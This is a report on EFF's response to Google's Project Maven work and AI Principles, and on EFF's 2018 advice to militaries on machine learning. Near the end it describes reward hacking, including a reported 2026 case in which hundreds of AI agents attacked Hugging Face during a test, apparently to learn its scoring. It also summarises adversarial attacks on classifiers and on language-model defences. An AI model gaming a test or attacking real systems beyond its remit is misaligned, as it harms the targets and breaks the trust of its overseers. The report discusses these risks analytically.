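# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's response to Google's Project Maven work and AI Principles, 2018 to 2026

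## Project Maven and EFF's questions to Google, spring 2018

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US nonprofit that campaigns and litigates for civil liberties in digital technology. In April 2018 it published a set of questions for companies considering artificial intelligence (AI) work for a military. It did so in response to Google's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. By the end of that summer, Google had decided to leave Maven and had adopted its first AI Principles. By then EFF had also published two more texts, one on those principles and one addressed to militaries.

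Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven with a memo of 26 April 2017. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that drones were sending back far more video than analysts could watch, and that Work wanted software to detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. The technology was to enter service in 90-day "sprints". Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, said in summer 2017 that the team would start with 38 classes of object, especially ones that mattered in the fight against Islamic State. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reported that he wanted one analyst to be able to do two or perhaps three times as much work as before.

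The Intercept (2018) found that Google's role was not visible at first because the contract ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company. On 6 March 2018, Conger and Cameron published Google's account of the work in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google said it was supplying TensorFlow APIs, programming interfaces to its open-source machine-learning library, for object recognition on unclassified data. It said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

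Google's staff described a larger role for the company than the TensorFlow statement did. Their letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, reprinted in South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA: Our employer shouldn't be in the business of war* (2018), calls Maven a "customized AI surveillance engine" that detects vehicles and tracks their movements. Documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) support this account. Google engineers were working continually with the military on the product, including its user interface, and in October 2017 a team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use it. The TensorFlow statement was probably true, but it omitted the engineers' work with the military.

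The size of the deal was also in dispute. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees it was worth "only" $9 million. In emails from September 2017, a member of Google's defence sales team put the whole deal at $25–30 million, including $15 million for Google over 18 months. The same person expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year.

The staff letter became public on 4 April 2018 with about 3,100 signatures. Its signers asked Google to cancel Maven and to adopt a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Greene told a staff meeting the following week that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work of this kind without them. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) reports that she regretted that the company had signed the Maven contract before it had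 such principles. In mid-May Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven and that the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures. Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) put the number above 4,000.

Academics joined the protest with an open letter the same month. More than 90 had signed it at its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 had signed by 25 June. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, attributed the decision to the hope of preventing a rebellion. Reports differed on when the existing contract would end. *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI* (2018) gave the end of 2019, while The Intercept (2019)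 gave March 2019, which matches an 18-month contract starting in September 2017.

### From a flagged object to a missile strike

EFF published its post on 5 April, the day after the staff letter came out. Cindy Cohn, then EFF's executive director, and Peter Eckersley, then its chief computer scientist, wrote the post. AFP's *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018) quotes both. Eckersley announced the post on the technology forum Slashdot under the title *Google Should Not Help the US Military Build Unaccountable AI Systems*. He and Cohn conceded that too few details were public for a definitive judgement, but they thought the published documents were enough to cast doubt on the phrase "non-offensive uses only".

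As EFF read the project, Google's systems would flag people or objects for human review, and in some cases a missile strike on them would follow. EFF called these "hefty ethical stakes", even with humans further along the "kill chain", the military's term for the sequence from finding and identifying a target to striking it. One contributor to the US Department of Defense's *Public Comments* lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Maven's software worked on finding and some of the tracking.

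A tool that labels objects in drone footage can affect who is killed. Suppose a drone films a town for ten hours, and the software marks certain vehicles and people for an analyst. The analyst confirms that a marked truck is a truck and follows it. If its movements look suspicious, the truck may go forward as a possible target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Everyone in this sequence can say no, but they are mostly considering things the software marked, and they get no alert about a bystander it missed.

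Breaking Defense had noticed the problem a year before EFF did, remarking that whoever prepares the information and the options effectively makes much of the decision. Cukor's productivity goal adds to the problem, because if one analyst covers two or three times as much video, each hour gets roughly a half or a third of the human attention it got before.

In the first battlefield trials, in December 2017, Project Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% a little over a week in, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Even at 80%, reviewers would still have to catch one wrong identification in every five. *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), raised a different concern about better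 accuracy, arguing that commanders will be tempted to reduce or drop human review as they come to trust the algorithms.

EFF's claim was about what the system was for. It did not allege that Google's software was used in a particular strike in 2018, and none of this evidence shows that it was. The Pentagon's own language supports EFF's claim. Cukor had spoken of people and computers working together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Fortune (2026) describes Maven's analysis of drone footage as "part of targeting workflows". Google's mention of unclassified data does little to rebut the claim, since a model trained on unclassified footage can still run on video from a battlefield. The term "non-offensive" seems to fit only if launching the missile is the only offensive act.

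### Why the company had to judge for itself

EFF did not accept that Google could leave these questions to the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon has rules of engagement and long experience of weapons testing and Google has neither. In EFF's view, a company could not assume that the military agency had fully assessed the risks, or that the company itself had no duty to assess them.

AI systems can fail in surprising ways. Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used to illustrate this with a photograph of a baby clutching a toothbrush, which an AI had captioned as a boy holding a baseball bat. In a military setting, such failures could be grave, subtle and hard to fix. Where settled public standards for safety or ethics exist, a manufacturer can meet them and fairly leave the rest to the buyer. Military AI had no such standards, and society had not agreed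 on them even for civilian uses.

EFF could have pressed this harder, because the Pentagon knew less about AI than Google did. Gregory Allen, a national security analyst whom Conger and Cameron quote, wrote that before Maven, "nobody in the department had a clue" how to buy and field AI properly. Cukor said the only way to build such a system was "with commercial partners alongside us". Since the Pentagon needed those partners' engineers to make the system work, it also needed them to see how it might go wrong.

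### The four questions

EFF advised companies, and the people in them, to be "extremely cautious" about any military work that could harm people, contribute to an arms race or unsettle relations between countries. It listed four questions as a minimum for those determined to go ahead.

**Is it possible to create strong, binding international institutions or agreements that define the acceptable military uses of AI and their limits?** EFF granted that this would be hard and called the current lack of such structures troubling. In particular, it said that law must govern the use of AI in identifying potential targets, which closely describes Maven. EFF's version of a treaty would therefore have covered the project. The academics also wanted a treaty, but theirs would prohibit autonomous weapons and so would not have covered a system whose output went to a human analyst.

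A company can also do least about this question, as commenters under Eckersley's Slashdot notice soon pointed out. One said that arms limits had worked reasonably well for battleships and nuclear weapons, which are large and easy to monitor. Another replied that an AI project needs only an inconspicuous computing cluster, and that anyone can copy the finished software. The comments are anonymous, but the difficulty they describe is real, and EFF offers no answer to it in its post.

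EFF asked whether Google had a robust process for studying and mitigating the dangers, both to safety and to geopolitical stability. It wanted to know whether the process applied before work began, during development and after deployment, whether it had enough expertise for subtle technical problems, and whether the people running it had the independence and authority to check the decisions of the company and the military. Greene's apology strongly suggests that no such process applied before work began, because Google had signed the contract before it started on its principles. In March Google was still developing "policies and safeguards", and in mid-May sources told Gizmodo that no document setting these out had appeared.

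The Pentagon's timetable also left little time for review. Maven reached the battlefield less than eight months after its founding memo, and its developers raised its accuracy from 60% to 80% with software updates during the trial. Cukor did talk about labelling data carefully beforehand and optimising the algorithms throughout their service life, but this was a process for making the software work better. Nothing public showed that anyone was responsible for asking whether faster targeting might escalate a conflict, let alone had the power to stop the work.

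EFF asked Google whether the military agencies awarding the contracts would promise not to put AI into autonomous offensive weapons. For defensive autonomous systems, EFF asked for careful engineering to prevent accidents and escalation, and questioned whether current methods of testing and formal verification were good enough. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It is poorly suited to image recognition because nobody can write a complete specification of what a truck looks like from the air.

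The public assurances about Maven fell short of what EFF was asking for. Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", which was a prediction rather than a commitment. Greene assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, but she spoke for the supplier, and the employees replied that the military could easily use it for those purposes once it had been delivered. In March, Nicholas (2018) reported in *DoD Deploys New Object Classification Algorithm Onboard ScanEagle UAS Platform* that the Pentagon had put a Maven algorithm on board a ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. The academics cited plans to do the same with armed drones. An armed drone with an algorithm on board is still some way from a drone that fires by itself, so the academics' phrase "a short step" may overstate how close it was. But if the Pentagon had no intention of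 building a drone that fires by itself, it would have given up little by committing to that in writing.

EFF asked whether there could be transparent, accountable oversight from an independent ethics board or similar body with the power to veto parts of the programme and make issues public. It noted that DeepMind, an AI company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had committed to independent ethics review. EFF knew of no such commitment from Google and doubted, given the staff letter, that even the internal discussion had been adequate.

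Of the four issues, Maven did worst on transparency, and the evidence for this grew stronger after EFF wrote. Emails published by The Intercept on 31 May showed that Google's contract with ECS barred press releases without mutual consent, and that Google's sales team expected the Defense Department to say nothing about the company without Google's approval. In the emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried that a story about Google "secretly building AI weapons" would damage the company's image. Many employees first heard of the project in late February 2018, when word spread internally. The Pentagon would not discuss contract details with reporters. Outside scrutiny then became harder. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the 2018 controversy, and its budget is classified, according to Lawfare's review of a history of the programme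 by the journalist Katrina Manson.

### The case for the work, and where EFF stood

Google said the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people "highly tedious work". This defence has some merit, since an analyst who has stared at video for hours misses things, and a system that reliably spots people near a target could keep a commander from killing them. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 2017, Allen reported strong praise from intelligence staff and called Maven's success "frankly incredible". Cukor spoke of an AI arms race, and Work had argued that the department needed machine learning to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries.

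Google's defenders could also say that its withdrawal would change little, because the military could keep using TensorFlow, which was open source, and Amazon had been in the running for the same contract. The open-source argument is the weaker one, since the Pentagon would probably not have paid $15 million for Google's help if the free software had been enough. The argument about competitors is stronger, though the employees answered that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the work no less risky for Google.

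The claim about saving lives depends on how often the software erred and how the military used its output, and outsiders could check neither. The academics went further and objected to "signature strikes", in which the military targets people for patterns of behaviour seen during long surveillance rather than for anything it knows they have done. Even perfect image recognition would not solve this problem, because the military could still be wrong about who was driving a correctly identified truck.

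AFP listed EFF among the groups that had "weighed in with support" for the employees' campaign, but EFF's position differed from theirs. The employees wanted Google to cancel Maven and permanently rule out warfare technology. The academics also wanted Google to end the contract, pledge to keep users' personal data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. EFF shared many of the employees' concerns and was "deeply worried" that the collaboration lacked safeguards, but it never asked Google to end the contract. It called the decision difficult and hoped that Google's leaders would "weigh it carefully". EFF's approach might have allowed a version of Maven under binding rules and an independent board with a veto, whereas the employees would not have accepted Maven under any amount of oversight.

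It is debatable how much that difference mattered in practice. Another Slashdot commenter thought the four questions set an impossibly high standard for any advanced weapons system. If so, EFF was politely recommending refusal, but the commenter seems only partly right. Google could not bring about international agreements, but it could have set up an independent board itself and made a commitment on autonomous weapons a condition of signing.

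Google's exit only partly met the employees' demand, since Google let the contract expire instead of canceling it. It addressed EFF's questions even less, because Maven continued under another contractor. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote to staff that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

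## Google's AI Principles and EFF's assessment, June 2018

Six days after Diane Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract, Sundar Pichai published the ethical principles she had promised. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The principles listed seven objectives for Google's AI applications and four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy.

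The objectives were general. The first six were that Google's AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. The seventh was to limit harmful uses of multipurpose technologies. For this objective, Google said it would consider a technology's main purpose, how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one, how unique it was, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom.

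The exclusions were firmer, since Google phrased them as refusals:

1. Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
2. Weapons, and other technologies with a "principal purpose or implementation" that is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
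3. Technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", whether they gather the information or use it.
4. Technologies with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. He also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

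### Would the exclusions have stopped Maven?

Google took on the Maven contract in September 2017. It later said it would not have bid if the principles had existed earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*. It is hard to tell from the principles which exclusion would have prevented the bid.

To judge overall harm, the reviewer would have had to predict whether Maven's good effects would outweigh the bad. Greene wrote on Google's blog, the same day as Pichai's post, that "saving lives was the overarching intent" of the contract. A reviewer who agreed with her would have allowed Maven, and one who expected many mistaken strikes would not. The benefits would go largely to US forces and the risks to people living under the drones, but the exclusion depends only on what Google believes and gives no guidance on how to weigh one group against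 the other. *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, an article by human rights academics in The Conversation, objected to any such weighing, because a company cannot make up for violating some people's rights by benefiting others.

The weapons exclusion, which most people had in mind, would clearly rule out software that steers a missile and clearly allow payroll software for the army. Maven falls between the two. The Department of Defense memo that founded the project, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), describes its aims as "actionable intelligence" and a lighter load for video analysts, neither of which is injury. But the same memo ties the work to the campaign against Islamic State, and Drew Cukor had spoken of helping weapon systems to detect objects.

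The exclusion would have supported refusing Maven but would not have required it. An analyst and a commander came between Maven's flag and any strike, so a reviewer could say that the software did not "directly" facilitate injury. But "implementation" seems to cover what the customer does with a product, whatever its purpose, so a reviewer could have refused the work if the military mostly used the flags to build target lists. Google would have struggled to find out whether it did, and Greene conceded in her post that the company could not control all later uses of its technology.

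Google's surveillance exclusion would probably have allowed Maven. The project used information for surveillance, so the exclusion would cover it only if that surveillance violated an accepted norm. Peter Asaro, who helped organise the academics' letter, told Bloomberg that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance are "all contested". It is difficult to violate an accepted norm when states do not agree on one, so the exclusion is weakest for new kinds of surveillance.

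The exclusion on international law has the same problem, and the word "purpose" adds another. Labelling vehicles in a video is not an unlawful purpose, even if the label later contributes to an unlawful strike. The academics' letter, published by ICRAC, cited UN special rapporteurs and legal scholars who questioned whether US targeted killings were lawful. The academics in The Conversation pointed out that international standards for business, including the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, cover the effects of a company's actions as well as their purpose. If Google had written "purpose or effect", its reviewer would have had to ask about the strikes.

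None of the four exclusions clearly rules out Project Maven. Google's statement that it would not have bid rested on its own interpretation of the principles, which a later executive could interpret differently.

A week after Google released the principles, Amnesty International pressed the company on Project Maven. In *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, Abdul Rahim noted that Google was still working on Maven and would be until 2019. She argued that if the project violated the principles, Google had no excuse not to cancel it immediately, and if it complied with them, the principles must have "fundamental loopholes". Greene had already said that the company "honors its contracts", would seek no further Maven work, and would meet its obligations in a way consistent with the principles.

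The exclusions cover deploying AI as well as designing it, with no exception for contracts already signed, so the principles did not apply only to new work. Greene said that finishing the work was consistent with the principles, and she did not ask for an exception. It is hard to see how nine more months of Maven could be consistent with principles that would have kept Google from bidding for it, so Abdul Rahim's argument seems right.

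### EFF's three concerns

EFF published a mostly favourable "quick preliminary analysis" on the day Google released the principles. EFF found them "well thought-out and promising" on many fronts and recommended that other technology companies consider similar guidelines, but said the real test would be how Google applied them. It called the principles "a good first step" that could become an excellent model for the industry if Google addressed three concerns.

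EFF's first concern was that Google had not committed to "independent, informed and transparent review", which left the public to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". EFF thought this arrangement was common in corporate governance and generally unfortunate, but argued that the stakes in AI were high enough to justify outside review in addition to internal review, with at least some public accountability. A reviewer could defend either permitting or barring Maven under the exclusions, so the decision depended heavily on who the reviewer was. In April, EFF had raised the idea of a board with the power to veto parts of a programme. Its June post asked for less and did not mention a veto.

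EFF also worried that by relying on "widely accepted principles" of law, Google was "potentially sidestepping some harder questions", because states had not settled how many of those principles apply to AI. For example, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that after talks in Geneva that April, 26 states were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiating any new law. Widely accepted principles on such weapons could therefore take a long time to emerge. EFF wanted companies to take the lead and explain "where, how and why" their work was consistent with international law and human rights. For Maven, Google would have had to publish its reasons for thinking the work lawful, which would have been awkward under a contract that restricted press releases.

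EFF wanted Google to state that "internationally accepted norms" on surveillance included the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, and did not merely mean the prevailing practice of countries spying on each other's citizens. These 13 principles apply human rights law to government surveillance of communications. More than 400 organisations had signed them, according to EFF's *Necessary and Proportionate* (2019). They require a state to set out its surveillance powers in clear law and prove that the surveillance is necessary for an important aim. The state typically needs prior approval from an impartial judge, and it should notify the people it watches unless a judge finds that notice would harm an investigation. Independent overseers should have access to all potentially relevant information, and the state should generally not stop companies from publishing details of their dealings with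 it over surveillance.

This standard is much stricter than "internationally accepted norms", but it was written for phone calls and emails and applies to drone video only by analogy. Some parts carry over well. For example, Maven's secrecy would have failed the transparency principle. Other parts fit badly, because no judge approves each hour of battlefield filming and nobody notifies the people being filmed. Google could have adopted EFF's standard and still argued that it didn't cover Maven.

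EFF went further and suggested that Google would do better to try to stay out of AI surveillance work entirely. Maven was an AI surveillance system by any ordinary reading, so following this suggestion would have kept Google out of it, although EFF had never asked the company to leave the project. The post's other proposals don't make clear whether Google should have worked on Maven.

### What EFF left out

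EFF did not discuss the wording of the weapons exclusion, although others did so immediately. Fortune (2018) said it was unclear which weapons have a "principal purpose" of causing injury. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at Oxford, wrote on Twitter that the phrase "injury to people" seemed to leave room for cyberattacks and for autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. He was right about the text, since a drone that destroys an unmanned radar station injures nobody. Google's executives described the pledge more broadly than it was written. Pichai said the company was "not developing AI for use in weapons", and Greene said it would not support AI for "weaponized systems". Perhaps for that reason, the Bloomberg column *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* described the document as "explicit" on weapons but vague nearly everywhere else.

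EFF also did not raise how easily Google could change the principles, which were company policy announced in a blog post and could be revised without anyone else's consent. A later version of Google's *AI Principles* adds a sentence after the exclusions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Google removed all four exclusions in February 2025. Independent review alone would not have stopped Google from changing the rules, because reviewers apply whatever rules the company has at the time. EFF could have asked Google to give notice of any change and explain it publicly.

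EFF wrote its post within hours and said that further analysis might bring up other issues, so it would be unfair to make much of this omission. Hardly anyone else saw the danger either. The academics writing in The Conversation welcomed Google's willingness to adapt because they hoped for stronger commitments. Lauren Weinstein, who had on balance been critical of Google's part in Maven, wrote that such principles would "always by necessity be works in progress".

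Weinstein (2018), in *Google's New AI Principles Are a Model for the World*, was more enthusiastic than EFF. He called the principles "Excellent", mainly because they were realistic, and defended Google's continued military work. He considered using AI to kill more people more efficiently entirely different from using it defensively against real evils. Google's principles do not draw that distinction, though many people would accept it. Their exclusions depend on injury, surveillance and law, and a defensive weapon can injure people too. Maven's supporters also described the project as protective.

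ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, was harsher than EFF in its analysis, *Google*, though it too called the principles a welcome start. Like EFF, it criticized the plans for review, finding no guarantee that the process would be transparent or that the self-regulatory bodies Google mentioned would be independent. It also objected that Google had not defined AI or harm, and had written "unfair bias" instead of "discrimination", a term that would have brought in human rights law. It asked Google to cite the relevant international standards precisely and to follow them everywhere, whatever local law required.

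ARTICLE 19 also noticed a problem with the surveillance exclusion that EFF had missed. Companies often collect data for ordinary reasons, and police or intelligence agencies then demand it, sometimes under laws that force the company to cooperate. A stricter norm in the exclusion would do little to prevent this, because few people would call an email service a surveillance technology.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, wanted Google and other companies to support a treaty. Its *Google, other companies must endorse ban* urged this shortly before Google released its principles, and argued that ethical principles mean little unless companies confront military uses of AI. The campaign welcomed Google's pledge, but the principles did not support a treaty.

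### What became of independent review

In December 2018 Google reported that its internal review process had three levels. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on technical and practical matters, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Google had completed more than 100 reviews. Most of the projects fitted the principles, but it had modified some and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. Although the process had kept a product off the market, it was still an internal review, which EFF had said was not enough.

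Outsiders got a rare look at how Google's internal review handled a military case when it approved Maven's next contractor. In an email to staff, which The Intercept obtained, Kent Walker stressed that the vendor would use a "basic compute service" and none of Google's cloud AI products. Google had promised only not to design or deploy *AI* in the excluded areas, so renting out computers for somebody else's AI arguably falls outside all four exclusions, even if that AI does exactly what Google's did. Walker's email did not name the vendor or specify the work, and Google's spokesperson would only repeat what was in it.

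Google came closest to outside review on 26 March 2019, when it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns and Dyan Gibbens, who ran an automation company working in energy and defence. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report summarising its discussions. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council's subjects would include whether Google should work on military applications.

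The council, the first outside body meant to advise on the principles, never met. Staff protest, which had helped to produce the principles ten months earlier, also helped to end the council. Thousands of employees signed a letter demanding the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over what they called her "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* records that another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

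Even if it had succeeded, Google's advisory council would have given EFF only part of what EFF wanted. *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), a member's account, describes plans to spend a full day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from members, "stress testing" a face recognition policy that the company had written internally. Bryson recalled that Google wanted people who would say exactly what they thought. Their criticism would have been informed, and the planned report would have made some of it public. But Google chose the members and the council could only advise, so it could not have stopped a contract like Maven.

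Google did not set up a replacement council in the years that followed, but it did consult outsiders on particular products. The best example, described in Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), is a tool that recognises celebrities in video. Google commissioned BSR, a nonprofit, to assess the tool's human rights risks. BSR warned that customers could use it for surveillance, and the product team adopted BSR's recommendations, which included restricting the tool to vetted customers and letting celebrities opt out. Outside review could evidently improve a product when Google asked for it, but the council of executives still made the final decision in the most difficult cases.

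Google also published a few of its reviews, but they revealed little about military work. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* describes three cases, on synthetic speech, a repository of AI models and gender bias in translation. The three cases in the 2020 report were a home camera, the celebrity tool and research on detecting deepfakes. By the time of its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google had moved the responsible innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. The wording of the four exclusions the team applied had not changed since June 2018.

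## EFF's advice to militaries, August 2018, and Project Maven since

Google's principles could at most keep Google out of military AI. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a white paper EFF published in August 2018, Eckersley argued that governments had plenty of resources to build such systems themselves, or could hire companies less accountable than Google to the public, consumers or their own engineers.

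EFF wrote the paper for military planners and defence contractors, who it thought might find Google employees' objections hard to understand. Eckersley therefore argued mostly from the military's own interests. His main point was that machine learning would fail in ways that armed forces would regret, regardless of whether using it was moral. He wanted them to keep it out of target selection, fire control (the aiming and firing of weapons) and most command, control and intelligence roles, "in the near future, and perhaps beyond that too".

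This advice was stricter than anything EFF had told Google. A military that followed the white paper would probably not have run Maven, because searching drone video for possible targets is intelligence work.

### The four dangers

Eckersley's first point was that machine learning systems are easy to fool. An image classifier learns from labelled examples which visual patterns go with which label. These are often not the patterns people rely on, so someone can alter an object in a way that hardly matters to a human observer but changes the label. His example was a turtle with markings that made computer vision systems classify it as a rifle. An attacker who can inspect the network can calculate which small changes most raise the score of the wrong label. An attacker without that access can submit test images and learn from the results. An enemy could also corrupt the examples a system learns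 from.

Classifiers also fail when no one is attacking them. They recognise only the kinds of object in their training data and behave unpredictably when shown anything else, and their confidence estimates are usually poor. A battlefield contains many more kinds of object than Maven's initial 38. EFF advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary could influence the input, which includalmost any use of a camera to observe an enemy.

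That advice still looks sound. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They did not test image classifiers, but Maven now uses language models as well.

The second danger was that AI would run on insecure computers. Computers built into equipment rarely receive automatic security updates and may get little human attention. If an enemy takes over a weapon with no crew, or one whose remote operator only approves targets picked by an algorithm, people may take longer to notice and may have no physical switch to turn it off. Someone who can seize one drone with an automated targeting system may also be able to seize every other drone that runs the same code.

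Eckersley's third concern was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Such systems had beaten people at Go and chess, but they tended to pursue the score in ways their designers had not intended, which researchers call "reward hacking". In a boat-racing game, a system that earned bonus points along the course drove its speedboat in loops to collect them and never finished the race. A designer can notice this in a game and change the scoring, but on a battlefield the first sign of a badly chosen objective might be an attack on the wrong people. The rules of a battlefield are also not settled, and opponents try to create situations new to the system.

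EFF called the reinforcement learning systems of 2018 unsuited to complex real-world deployment. That is no longer true of reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train AI agents that write software and carry out other long tasks for very large numbers of people. But reward hacking still occurs. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, described a serious case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The break-in also supports Eckersley's worry about insecure computers, since Hugging Face was a real company with real defences.

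Eckersley considered the fourth danger the greatest. When rival militaries deploy many automated systems, those systems will react to each other, and nobody can model all the interactions in advance. Suppose one country's software classifies a rival's patrol as preparation for an attack and puts its missile batteries on higher alert. The rival's software detects the change and raises its own forces' alert level. The two countries could end up at war without anyone having decided to fight, even though each step may be reasonable given the one before.

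Eckersley's analogy was the US stock market crash of 2010, in which a single trader's orders interacted with automated trading programs and helped wipe out about a trillion dollars. The analogy shows that this kind of failure can happen among systems that work as designed. It is a weaker guide to how likely a war is, because trading programs act in fractions of a second without human approval, while most military systems still have people between a warning and a response. But Eckersley also noted that markets and computer networks can generally recover from such a collapse, while a country might not recover from an exchange of missiles.

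### What EFF wanted militaries to do

EFF made six recommendations:

1. Support international agreements or institutions to control kinds of systems whose instability could threaten peace.
2. Leave the leadership of AI research to civilians, and use machine learning outside the kill chain.
3. Pay for research that makes AI more predictable and robust.
4. Publish that research and invite other countries to take part in it.
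5. Give defensive cybersecurity a higher priority, with larger budgets relative to offensive work.
6. Talk to rival militaries and agree on ways to stop automated systems from setting each other off.

The second recommendation would have changed the most. Eckersley thought militaries could gain a great deal from AI in logistics, systems design, the diagnosis and repair of equipment, and the defence of computer networks. Mistakes in these areas do less harm; a program that wrongly predicts an engine failure wastes a mechanic's time. Defense One's *How DOD should plan for AI* passed this advice on to the defence industry, so the paper reached some of its intended readers.

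In the fourth recommendation, Eckersley asked militaries to give away methods for making AI reliable, a large concession for organizations that usually keep an advantage secret. He reasoned that the United States would be safer in peacetime if Russia's autonomous weapons did not react unpredictably to situations missing from their training data. Reliability would make accidents less likely, but it would also make Russian weapons more dangerous in a war. Eckersley acknowledged the temptation to race and said that militaries should resist it. He also said that, in the language of game theory, cooperation is "a dominant equilibrium", which seems too optimistic if he meant actual restraint as well as talks. A dominant strategy is the best choice whatever the other side does, and a country that holds back while its rival goes ahead could easily end up worse off.

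### A military researcher's view

On 28 August 2018 the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, published Larry Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War*. Lewis had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the military, and he thought the public debate was focused on the wrong risks. He rated four common concerns as low operational risks, meaning they were unlikely to cause many civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

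Lewis responded to the claim that AI would destroy the world by saying that this required general AI, which could reason across many kinds of problem as people do. He considered general AI decades away, if it was possible at all, and said military systems would be narrow tools for particular tasks. He also responded to the claim that autonomous weapons were already unlawful under the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to "the public conscience". Lewis thought opinion polls were a poor guide to that conscience, because people had also feared telephones and computers when they were new.

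The third was that nobody would be accountable when a machine killed the wrong people. Lewis answered that the military would investigate up the chain of command, as it would for a faulty missile. The last was that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians. Lewis pointed out that this depends on the setting, since software can distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner far more easily than an insurgent from a villager with a gun. A military could certify each system only for settings where it worked, and compare its error rate with human soldiers'.

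None of this rebuts EFF's white paper, which hardly depends on any of the four concerns. The two documents agree on several points. Lewis warned that ordinary testing was ill-suited to AI, that a breakdown in communications could lead to escalation, and that operators would trust machines too much. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile and recommended shooting it down. The operator approved the shot despite having information showing that the jet was not a missile, and the pilot died. Lewis also thought it unethical to use opaque algorithms for targeting without independent verification. He observed that governments were paying less attention to AI like Maven's than to autonomous weapons, though Maven was already in use.

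EFF wanted to keep machine learning out of targeting until the technology was much better understood, while Lewis wanted to use it with better training and checks, partly because soldiers might then mistake fewer civilians for fighters. His argument depended on the military doing those checks. His distinction between narrow and general AI also no longer holds up well, now that Maven includes language models that can interpret documents, answer questions and propose plans.

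### Maven without Google

The Pentagon continued Project Maven despite EFF's advice and Google's departure. Palantir, a data analysis company, joined shortly after Google withdrew and became Maven's main industry partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* records that Amazon, Microsoft and ECS Federal, the company through which Google's original contract ran, have also supplied technology.

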